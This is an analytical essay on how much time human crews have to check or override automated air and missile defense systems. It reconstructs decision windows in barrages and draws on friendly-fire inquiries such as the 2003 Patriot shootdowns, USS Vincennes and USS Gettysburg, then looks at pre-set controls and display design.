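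Launches then fell quickly. The Jerusalem Post, citing JINSA, reported over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day, evidently counting those fired at all of Iran's targets, and an average of under 30 a day in the second week. Crews who had faced dozens of tracks at once would have had a better chance of treating each missile separately.

These counts alone aren't enough to work out how many tracks went unexamined. Many batteries share the defense of a country, so no single crew faced all 40 missiles. Eighteen minutes between waves is ample time for a crew to recover, so the important interval is the seconds between missiles within a wave, which none of these sources reports.

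The best-described case is Iran's attack on Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, on June 23, 2025. *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (Altman, 2025) reports the account of General Dan Caine, chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two American Patriot batteries with about 44 soldiers had stayed behind, and Qatari Patriot crews joined the defense. The lieutenant directing the fire, who was 25 or 26, expected to have about two minutes. President Trump said Iran had warned that it would fire 14 missiles.

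Examining 14 tracks at 4 seconds each takes 56 seconds, so one officer could have looked at them all if the tracks were usable from the start of the two minutes. If they became usable only at 100 kilometers, as in the earlier worked example, the window was about 38 seconds, enough to examine nine. Caine said the soldiers had "only seconds to make complex decisions". But identifying the tracks, the hardest decision, was unusually easy that evening because commanders had warned the crews of an attack and told them to point their launchers north, and most aircraft had left the base days earlier. One approval for the whole group would therefore have been reasonable. Caine did not say whether the batteries were on automatic.

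### What the crews' accounts suggest about modes

Most officers who speak in public describe a person giving consent. Retired Colonel David Shank, a former Patriot battalion commander, told The War Zone in *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that a human decision maker ultimately directs a lower echelon to engage a specific target. The Patriot officer White quotes also said that higher echelons tell the crew what is and isn't a threat.

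Flash describes such an order in March 2026. Saudi Arabia's operations center detected two ballistic missiles heading for refineries and assigned them to a Greek Patriot battery at Yanbu. A few minutes later the battery fired two interceptors and destroyed both missiles. With two missiles and several minutes, an order had time to pass down a chain of command.

Even so, an order to engage a target does not show which mode the battery was in, because a crew can carry it out by pressing a button or by letting the system fire automatically. Shank was describing how the chain of command works and was not asked about modes.

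The Arrow system, which Israel uses against long-range ballistic missiles, has more time and more people. Ohana's *'There are nights we'll never forget'* describes a shift of one commander and four interception officers. If each track takes 4 seconds and 30 seconds are available, four officers could examine 28 tracks in total. A missile from Iran or Yemen takes about 10 minutes to arrive, yet the officers say they must decide within seconds, because the newest interceptor, Arrow 3, has to meet the missile far away and high up. Political and military leaders decide beforehand which areas to protect and which interceptor to use, and the battalion's commander said those instructions change hourly. The officers therefore apply these instructions to each missile, which takes less time than deciding from scratch whether to fire.

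Iron Dome crews have the shortest windows. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, Lt. O, an officer responsible for the Haifa area, says that he approves interceptions himself and that for some rockets he has "only three to five seconds". By the estimates above, that is enough time to press a button but not to check much. His account makes sense if the computer has already predicted the impact point and he is confirming its answer.

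His colleague on the Gaza border, Lt. N, commanded a battery on October 7, 2023, when Hamas fired around 3,000 rockets in four hours, or one every 5 seconds across the whole front. In the 2014 war, Iron Dome selected about 800 of 4,500 rockets and mortar bombs for interception, or 18%, according to CSIS. If the same share held in 2023, the defense had to intercept one rocket every 27 seconds on average, with the work divided among several batteries, and an officer could approve those interceptions one by one.

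But the rockets did not arrive evenly. Ynet's *Iron Dome heroes* describes barrages of dozens that morning. If 36 rockets came together, six or seven of them (18%) would have needed intercepting. An operator could handle four tracks in the 18 seconds calculated for a rocket fired from 7 kilometers, but not even one in the 3 seconds at Sderot. In the heaviest minutes, the crews probably approved groups of interceptions or let the system fire on its own, though no account confirms this. Lt. N's remark to the newspaper that "it is all automatic in your head" was about her training, not the battery's mode.

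Crews may normally approve interceptions in groups. A soldier told Israel Today that crews decide how many rockets in a barrage to shoot down, because reloading takes minutes and Hamas fires as many at once as it can. A crew can make this decision about ammunition without examining each rocket.

### One drone and many drones

Drones fly slowly enough for a person to handle one by hand. Lt. O recalled having time to ask a superior for permission before shooting down a drone sent to collect intelligence. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that a crew usually makes all its decisions about a drone in minutes.

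In the 155 seconds of the earlier example, one operator could make checked approvals for ten drones at 15 seconds each, or engage five by hand at 30 seconds each. Small drones are hard to detect, and these numbers fall quickly if the radar picks them up late. Shank said that a radar operator who isn't looking for something of a Shahed's size and speed won't see it. If the gun's radar first tracks the drones at 4 kilometers, the window shrinks to 35 seconds, enough to approve two or engage one by hand.

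Existing control systems make the problem worse. Grigoraș and Mușat, of a Romanian officers' academy, explain in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that operators have to analyze each radar track and activate a weapon against each target individually, even on the U.S. Army's Forward Area Air Defense system. While they work on one drone, others pass. Operators must also follow friendly aircraft and choose between weapons, which distracts them from identifying tracks. Grigoraș and Mușat want software to choose and run the interception while a person keeps authority over identification. They give no measured time per track. They also claim that automatic selection would be completely free of human error, but the people who write and set up the software can make mistakes.

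If people still identify the targets, they may be doing the slowest step. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that telling friend from foe is especially hard when both sides fly the same commercial drones, as in Ukraine. Some weapons also handle only one target at a time. A laser has to stay on one drone until the drone is destroyed and then swing to the next, so a faster operator would still have to wait for the laser.

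Drones have also got through in attacks of only one or two, so a hit doesn't prove that the operators were overloaded. On October 17, 2023, militias sent two drones at al-Asad, a base in Iraq that American forces use. The defenders shot one down, and the other, though damaged, got through and injured several soldiers. The next day, two drones attacked the al-Tanf garrison in Syria, and one hit it.

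By 2026 the numbers were far larger. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates counted 209 drones and 137 ballistic missiles on the first day of the war and said it intercepted 195 of the drones. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counted between 190 and 392 drone strikes a day across the region from March 2 to 8. Spread evenly over a day, 209 drones would arrive one every 7 minutes, which a single crew could handle by hand, so attackers send them in groups.

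Mixing drones with missiles also forces a crew to work on two timescales at once. In June 2026, Iran aimed 30 drones and missiles at Kuwait, and at least one drone hit the international airport, killing one person and injuring 63. *One minute to impact* (Harding, 2026) quotes the analyst Francis Tusa, who thought the defenders might have as little as 45 seconds to respond to some attacks on Kuwait. At 4 seconds a track, a crew could handle eleven tracks in that time. If it spends those seconds on the missiles, as it should, the drones will meanwhile fly more than 2 kilometers closer at the speed assumed above. Jeremy Binnie of the defense intelligence company Janes told Harding that there would always be gaps in short-range defenses against drones, so a shortage of weapons may explain the airport hit as well as a shortage of attention does.

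## Testing the comparison against real shootdowns

Public accounts of barrages seldom describe individual decisions, because a crew that handles its tracks correctly leaves little to investigate. When a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, an inquiry usually establishes what was on the screens, who gave the order and how much time had passed. The estimated decision windows and takeover times can be checked against those findings.

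A crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile thinks it must act before the missile would hit. The aircraft isn't going to hit anything, so the crew could safely wait, and it can have much more time than it thinks.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

American and allied forces deployed about 60 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, called their missile defense "a substantial success". Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was protecting, and the batteries engaged all nine. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the panel judged the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

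The same force shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On March 23, 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, after the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. On April 2, a battery destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

The British Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Writers on automated weapons often repeat that Patriot crews in 2003 had ten seconds or less to overrule the computer. The Tornado crew's minute was also longer than the 6 seconds an operator had in the earlier example, where an aircraft 25 kilometers away released an anti-radiation missile, which threatens the crew itself.

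A minute is plausible because the object was an aircraft flying at an aircraft's speed. Assuming it approached at 250 meters per second and the other assumptions stay the same, a track that begins 25 kilometers away leaves 45 seconds instead of 6, and one that begins about 29 kilometers away leaves a minute. The ten seconds may refer to a veto in automatic mode. But the board described the crew as launching the missile, so this was probably one of the 2003 engagements that, according to Kahn and colleagues, a person confirmed in semi-automatic mode.

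The crew saw a symbol for an unidentified object coming straight at the battery. The Tornado had not answered the IFF query, and its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were based on missiles from around the world, and nobody had adapted them to Iraq. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a neighboring battery to relay messages. The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

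By the earlier estimates, a minute is enough to check a track before approving a shot, and even to reclassify it if another unit knows what it is. The crew therefore had seconds in which it could have saved the Tornado, but its training discouraged it from using them.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains where that training came from. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Apparent success against Iraq's Scuds in 1991 then encouraged a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practiced routines until they were good at them, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. The Army's board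 of inquiry concluded that crews with such limited training should not operate so lethal a weapon.

Hawley's analysis was a reconstruction after the event. Major General Michael Vane commissioned it to find out how the air defense branch got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. A question framed that way can easily lead to an account in which everything led up to the shootdowns. But the Defense Science Board, working separately, also found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

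### The F/A-18 and the automatic mode

No comparable time is public for the F/A-18. Under the earlier assumptions, a crew facing a real ballistic missile would have had about 30 to 38 seconds, and perhaps more in this case because Iraq's missiles were relatively slow. That would have been long enough to make a check and then approve a shot.

In this engagement, an order to ready the launchers let the system fire because it was in automatic mode. More time would have helped only if somebody had realized what the order would do. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would have had to give a separate launch command and could have asked more questions first.

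The questions might not have produced answers. The Defense Science Board found that the American IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that major air defense systems did not share and match their tracks as people assumed. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its own battalion headquarters as its closest connection, and even that link was sometimes weak. Without outside evidence, an operator with another 30 seconds would mostly have kept looking at the same wrong symbol.

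### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The panel gave another reason to doubt the labels. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, which the panel rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Because many aircraft each passed many batteries, the panel estimated that Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

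Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one for every 20,500 flights, but Hawley counts only 11 engagements by American units in the war, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of engagements can be errors even if the error rate per flight is tiny. With only nine real missiles to engage, Patriot could have made no more than one such error in about 450,000 flights for 99% of its engagements to be correct. That is 1/22 of the actual rate.

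The two labels also differed in accuracy. The software labeled the target a ballistic missile in ten of the 11 engagements and was right in nine of them. The one target it labeled an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, whose crew was killed. A single engagement is weak evidence about the software, but the operators had another reason for doubt. Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the invasion. Operators who had considered this beforehand might have needed only a moment to question the label.

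These odds would be different in a heavier attack. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and Patriot had made the same two errors, about 2% of the engagements would have been wrong. The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic protocol, but considered it a poor match for this war. It recommended software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

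On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat.

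That is more time than any earlier estimate for an approval, and enough to reclassify a target many times. A person gave consent, so the automation did not fire on its own. The captain also let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had first planned to shoot.

Aegis's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing steadily at an ordinary speed for an airliner and sending a civilian IFF code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. One also reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to query the area around the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft. The crew called the airliner on emergency frequencies and got no reply. Someone suggested it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark.

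The investigators called the error "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress had fitted the information to the attack they expected. The crew had been told to watch for Iranian F-14 fighters and was already under fire from boats, so a fighter joining the attack seemed plausible. The displays didn't help, because the large screens did not show altitude and an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Some later analysts also think the captain asked about the airliner using an old track number, which the system had since reassigned to another aircraft that was descending. The teams in Hutchins and Kowalski's simulator mixed up track numbers in the same way.

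A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, followed the same airliner, and its captain concluded that the plane was no threat. This is the closest thing in the public record to a controlled comparison, since both captains were judging the same aircraft over roughly the same minutes. The comparison is imperfect because nobody was shooting at Sides and the airliner was heading toward Vincennes. Still, it shows that there was enough time to judge the aircraft correctly.

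More time might still have helped the crew of the Vincennes. The airliner was about ten nautical miles away when the ship fired, and at 380 knots it would have taken another 95 seconds to arrive overhead. In that time, somebody could have reread the altitude as the aircraft kept climbing. But the crew had misread the same number for minutes, and a real fighter might have attacked before the 95 seconds were over. A display that showed the aircraft was climbing would probably have helped more than the extra time.

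### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on December 21, 2024 (early on December 22 in the Red Sea), the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was protecting. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another Super Hornet. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* give most of the public detail, and the table combines their accounts.

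| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | Link 16, the network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, works badly and often fails. The cruiser's IFF equipment has repeated faults. |
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches strikes on Yemen. |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down. |
| During the evening | The Houthis fire back sooner than expected. Commanders reassign some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprises Gettysburg's captain. |
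| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The cruiser restores full radar coverage, which it had reduced so that its helicopter could land. Observers aboard believe that all friendly aircraft are back. |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires two SM-2 missiles at two Super Hornets, which it had tagged as "unknown". It targets a third but does not fire. |
| From 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's legal officer sees friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us." |
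| Until about 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire or break off the engagement. |

How long the captain had to consider each track is not public. In the earlier example, a sea-skimming missile flying just below the speed of sound would have given him about 57 seconds. An aircraft preparing to land, at an assumed height of 300 meters, would clear the horizon of that example's antenna about 88 kilometers away and, at 130 meters per second, take over 11 minutes to reach the ship. The reduced radar coverage, the failed data link and radar problems on the group's early-warning aircraft may have used up most of that time.

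The investigation treated the shots as the captain's decision, so the ship was probably in a mode that required consent. Although what he could see was misleading, investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that it was "neither responsible nor prudent". He had lost his grasp of the situation, and the people around him in the combat information center could not help him regain it.

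According to TWZ, the watch didn't know that the IFF system was faulty, so the lack of a friendly reply looked like evidence about the aircraft when it was a result of the fault. Knowing about the fault would have helped more than a few extra seconds, because it would have given somebody a reason to doubt the label.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates who press a doubt until somebody acts on it. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The senior officer who approved the investigation also accepted that he had failed to assess how the risks were adding up. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that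 Navy officials called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat.

### Why the warning did not save the first aircraft

The first Super Hornet's crew saw the launch but thought the missile was meant for a drone until it climbed and turned toward them. Assuming the missile traveled 20 kilometers at the SM-2's listed speed of about 1,200 meters per second, it would have reached them in about 17 seconds. They would have had only part of that time to call the ship.

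By the earlier estimate, someone aboard Gettysburg would have needed roughly 6 to 16 seconds to act on the call. A warning from the cockpit could hardly have saved this aircraft, whatever the ship's crew did.

The crew of the second aircraft saw the first one explode and then saw another missile launch. About a minute separated the two engagements, several times the estimated time for a prompted veto. The public timeline is too coarse to show whether the radio call came before or after the second launch, but the group's staff had not stopped the firing by then. TWZ reports that the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Nobody countermanded the engagements until several minutes after the second missile had passed, and the ship could have fired at other aircraft during that time.

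The second crew escaped because the missile's motor burned out and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, not because of the warning or anything the ship's operators did.

### Kuwait, 2026

Three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the U.S. command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

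"Air defenses" suggests ground-launched missiles, and many people first assumed that a Patriot battery was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the objection that a ballistic missile looks very different from an F-15E on radar, and that all three jets would have had to fail to identify themselves.

People familiar with the matter soon told Air & Space Forces Magazine that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer favored a missile from the ground as the cause, according to *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal reported the same from three people who knew of the initial reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The magazine and the Journal may have shared some sources.

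Some physical evidence fits this account. Images that circulated online appear to show one F-15E falling with both tail fins missing. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. But he found the shootdowns perplexing, because a pilot should check an unknown aircraft by IFF and then by eye, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. A former Hornet pilot quoted in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* wondered whether a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong target, but called even that "bordering on implausible".

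CENTCOM declined to comment on the reports about the Kuwaiti jet while its investigation continued. Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire without naming the weapon, and no official finding has established which weapon was used.

We can therefore learn little about automated defenses from this case. If a fighter fired, a pilot made the decision, possibly with an F-15E in view, and the comparison between a battery's window and its operator's takeover time does not apply. If a battery fired, we would need to know its mode and whether an operator approved three tracks separately or as a group, and neither is known. In both cases, the time between the first and third hits would matter, because a warning might have saved the later aircraft.

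### Engagements that somebody stopped

The clearest well-known case of a commander preventing a mistaken engagement comes from the 1982 Falklands War. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who led the British carrier group, describes it in his memoir *One Hundred Days*. An Argentine Boeing 707 had been shadowing his ships, and he had permission to shoot it down. When another large aircraft approached, one of his ships prepared to fire. Woodward asked his staff whether an airline route crossed the area. The aircraft's track lay on a direct line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro, so he withheld permission to fire. The aircraft was a Brazilian airliner.

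He succeeded by asking one question, and the answer came from outside the radar picture. The system also needed his consent, so he only had to refuse, rather than notice an engagement already under way and stop it. There seems to be no equally clear public account of an operator vetoing a wrong engagement by a Patriot or Aegis system in automatic mode.

The third Super Hornet near the cruiser Gettysburg may be such a case. The ship targeted it but did not fire, and the public accounts don't explain why. An operator may have recognized the jet, the cease-fire calls may finally have reached someone, or the system may not have had a good shot. Only the first two would count as a takeover.

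Successful takeovers must be more common than the public record suggests, because armed forces investigate losses and a successful takeover prevents one. If an operator changes a label from hostile to friend and the aircraft flies home, there is no board of inquiry, and the crew may never learn that a battery mistook their aircraft for a missile. The unit may not want to publicize the mistake either. The Gettysburg near misses became public largely because the first missile hit an aircraft.

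If Patriot's software had wrongly labeled 20 friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003 and operators had caught 18 of them, they would have caught 90% of the errors, and the two shootdowns would be the ones they missed. If the software had made only two such errors, operators would have caught none. Either way, the public record would be two shootdowns in 11 engagements. Hawley's 18% measures how often the shots were wrong, so we can't use it to work out how often operators stopped a wrong shot.

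An army whose defense system records its tracks could count how many labels operators changed and how many engagements they halted, and measure how long each correction took. The laboratory studies lack those times. The army would need to check the counts carefully, because operators may also have halted correct engagements.

### Minutes that did not help

The table lists the four cases, with the two Patriot shootdowns in separate rows. The last column is a judgment about what would probably have happened.

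| Case | Time available | Control mode | What operators could see | What they did | Would more seconds have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute, according to the British board | Probably semi-automatic | An unidentified track coming straight at them, labeled as an anti-radiation missile | Fired early, as trained | Yes, probably, if they had waited for the track to change |
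| F/A-18, 2003 | Not public; perhaps 30 seconds or more | Automatic | A track labeled as a ballistic missile | Gave an order to get ready that allowed the system to fire | Only if somebody had noticed the mode |
| Flight 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Human consent | Correct data that was hard to read | Misread the data and fired | Doubtful |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not public; minutes if the radar and data links had worked | Probably human consent | Tracks tagged "unknown", with no sign that IFF was faulty | Fired twice and did not react to warnings | Doubtful for the first aircraft; a minute was available for the second |
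| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Shot down three aircraft | Unknown |

None of the inquiries found that a crew recognized the error but had too little time to act. Short windows contributed indirectly to both Patriot shootdowns. Ballistic and anti-radiation missiles leave so little time that the Army gave crews an automatic mode and trained them to fire early. Those habits helped against nine real missiles, but the crews then applied them to aircraft that would have allowed more time. Gettysburg couldn't call back its first missile after the warning because the window was too short, but the mistake had already happened by then.

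The Vincennes crew had minutes and a correct track but still reached the wrong conclusion. The Gettysburg crew may have had less time, and it also had no reason to doubt what it believed. Under the earlier comparison, human approval would have counted as feasible for Vincennes, and it probably was. But the comparison only tests whether a person has time to check a track, not whether they will check it or find the right fact.

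The comparison is more reliable when it shows that the window is too short for a check. These shootdowns don't test that part of the comparison, because none involved a gun or a short-range rocket defense. The most useful cases to add would be aircraft engaged by those systems and mistaken engagements that operators stopped.

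## Decisions that can be made before the attack

Even if nobody will have time to examine a track during an attack, a commander can decide beforehand how the weapon should treat tracks of that kind. For example, the commander can authorize the system to fire at anything falling toward the base at a ballistic missile's speed, with time to ask for advice first. But the commander has to decide without seeing the actual track, and the decision must still be right when the track appears.

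How long a setting stays right depends on how often the situation changes. If changes that make a setting wrong, such as a new flight plan for friendly aircraft, happen at random about once every six hours, a setting that is an hour old has a 15% chance of being out of date, and one that is 12 hours old has an 86% chance. A crew that reviews its settings every hour would have wrong settings about 8% of the time, compared with 75% for a crew that reviews them once a day. The six-hour figure is an assumption, and changes in a real war tend to come in bunches. Still, the example suggests why the instructions for Israel's Arrow crews change hourly.

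### Five settings and how they fail

Kahn and colleagues list controls that the U.S. Army and Navy both use to direct these weapons in advance: rules of engagement, weapons control status, criteria for firing in self-defense, and orders governing the airspace. Commanders develop these controls for a particular theater of war. All of them existed in 2003, when Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. The table covers the five settings that matter most to an operator. Its lead times are estimates.

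| Setting | Who usually sets it | How long before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode on or off | The crew or its battalion, following standing guidance | Minutes to hours; the guidance may be months or years old |
| Sectors and speeds that qualify for automatic fire | Engineers write the basic criteria; the ship or battery chooses among the options | Years for the criteria, hours for the options |
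| Safe corridors for friendly aircraft | Airspace staff at the theater headquarters | About a day |
| Weapons control status | The area air defense commander, or a lower officer with delegated authority | Hours, with changes possible in minutes |
| Tracks that always need consent | The theater commander, through the rules of engagement | Days to months |

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default for Patriot, so crews in Iraq began with a setting chosen before anyone knew how few missiles Iraq would fire. After the first shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a person to take a second look at each track. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

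The arrangement failed within ten days of the first shootdown, when an officer's order to ready the launchers caused one of them to fire. One command both prepared the launcher and released the missile. A separate release command would have kept the second look before firing. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch, but Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

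Operators can set in advance the sectors and speeds at which the system may engage tracks without their approval. If automatic fire applies only above 600 meters per second, it excludes an aircraft approaching at 250 meters per second but includes a ballistic missile at 1,500. A speed limit cannot separate a cruise missile at 290 meters per second from a jet at the same speed, so those tracks have to be separated by sector. On Aegis, for example, the crew can have the system send identification queries automatically within a chosen geographic area.

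Sectors go out of date when the defender moves. A ship traveling at 25 knots covers about 93 kilometers in two hours, and a sector that moves with it may by then include an airline route. Speed limits can fail because they check the radar track, which may not correspond to a real object. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference with the radar created the false ballistic missile track in the second shootdown, so the track would probably have passed any speed test. The interceptor was searching for that nonexistent missile when it found the Navy jet.

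Safe corridors are routes, heights and times that friendly aircraft agree to keep to, so that a battery can recognize them by where they are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-52* calls this procedural control. Under positive control, by contrast, controllers identify and direct each aircraft as it flies. Procedural control still works when radios and data links fail, but only if pilots can keep to the plan. An aircraft flying at 130 meters per second that is five minutes late is 39 kilometers from where the battery expects it. A pilot with a damaged aircraft may have to ignore the corridor. Commanders may also change an aircraft's task, as happened before the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American jets in 2024.

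An enemy who learns the route of a corridor set aside for friendly aircraft can use it too. If the system ignores everything in the corridor, it leaves a gap in the defense, and if it doesn't, friendly aircraft are not safe there. Commanders can change the route often, but then every pilot and battery has to receive each change.

Weapons control status sets how sure crews must be before firing. Under "weapons free", they may engage anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defense commander, who is responsible for defending the theater's airspace, uses this status, warning levels and direct fire orders. The doctrine allows the commander to delegate authority for all three down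 to the tactical level.

The status can fail because a battery does not learn that it has changed. The battery that shot down the British Tornado relied on a neighbor to relay messages. The status can also fail because the self-defense exception allows a crew to fire under any status if it believes a missile is coming at it.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force ended that exception for Patriot, which could no longer fire even in self-defense unless Air Force controllers approved the particular shot. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for approval. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The 10 to 45 seconds Lt. Shavit needed to get permission for a drone would have used up from about a quarter to all of the 38 seconds calculated earlier for a ballistic missile. When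 Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot.

Rules of engagement can require consent to fire on some kinds of track and not others. Under *Air and Missile Defense in Theater Operations*, a chapter of an older U.S. Army manual, the area air defense commander develops the rules and the theater commander approves them. An obvious division is to let the system fire at ballistic missiles without consent but require it for anything that might have a crew. Hawley's studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported this division. He found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because its software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

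The battery in the second shootdown was in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the Army could evidently make this division. The division failed because it depended on the computer's label, which was wrong. A stricter rule could also require consent whenever a friendly aircraft is near the expected intercept point. That might have saved the Navy jet, but the battery would have needed to know where the jet was, and in 2003 air defense systems shared their tracks poorly.

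### Similar automation, different amounts of control

The Army and Navy give their crews different amounts of control over nearly the same functions, a difference Kahn and colleagues attribute to doctrine, staffing and training. The Army made automatic mode the default and trained its crews largely through routine drills, whereas the Navy teaches its sailors that the equipment may be faulty. One Navy training manual describes combat systems training as "a never-ending process" that sailors must approach aggressively until their actions become almost second nature.

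If a Patriot crew uses the computer for both identification and engagement, the main decision left to a person is whether to stop it. On an Aegis ship, sailors can identify tracks by hand while the system engages automatically. If the ship's settings require a hostile identity before firing, the sailors' judgment controls what the system may shoot, and they can make that judgment while the track is still far away. Against a slow sea-skimming missile, they would have 57 seconds to consider it, much more than the 8 seconds they would have to veto an automatic shot.

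Kahn and colleagues do not show that the services' policies explain the whole difference, though, and some of the Navy's extra control may come from the engineering. Aegis has separate rules for automatically querying a track's identity, identifying it and removing false tracks, and a crew can switch on any of them alone. Kahn and colleagues describe a single automatic identification mode for Patriot, and Hawley describes its automatic engagement mode as mostly all or nothing. A ship also has more people in its combat center, and its captain controls its weapons, while a Patriot battery gets permission to fire from the Air Force.

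The comparison also doesn't show that the Navy's approach leads to fewer mistakes, because two services and a handful of shootdowns are too few to compare error rates. A Navy captain ordered the shootdown of the Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Gettysburg captain probably gave consent in 2024. The comparison does show that an army can leave people more control without buying a different machine, and that it then has to prepare them to use it.

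### Shortening the time a person needs

Commanders can also reduce the time an operator needs after a track appears. They can have the system alert the operator earlier, show the reasons for a label, and hand over work in steps.

Earlier alerts help because an operator who is already looking at the right track needs less time to take over. The closest measurements come from driving experiments, which suggest that more warning helps up to a point, after which people may mistake the alert for a false alarm. The radar's range stays the same, so an earlier alert has to be sent while the system's assessment is still uncertain.

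False alarms could be a serious problem when many friendly aircraft are flying. If 1% of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war had set off an early alert, crews would have received about 410 false alerts and nine real ones. An operator who learns that only one alert in 47 is real will probably stop hurrying. Alerts based on outside information, such as the warning before Iran's attack on Al Udeid in 2025, avoid much of this problem because the crew knows when to expect an attack.

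Displays that show why the computer classified a track are better supported by evidence. The Navy's prototype display, which listed the evidence for and against each assessment, helped teams act in time, although the list may not have been the part that helped. For the Tornado, such a display might have listed the descending path toward the battery, the speed and the missing reply to the identification query. An operator could then have considered whether a returning jet with a faulty transponder would look the same.

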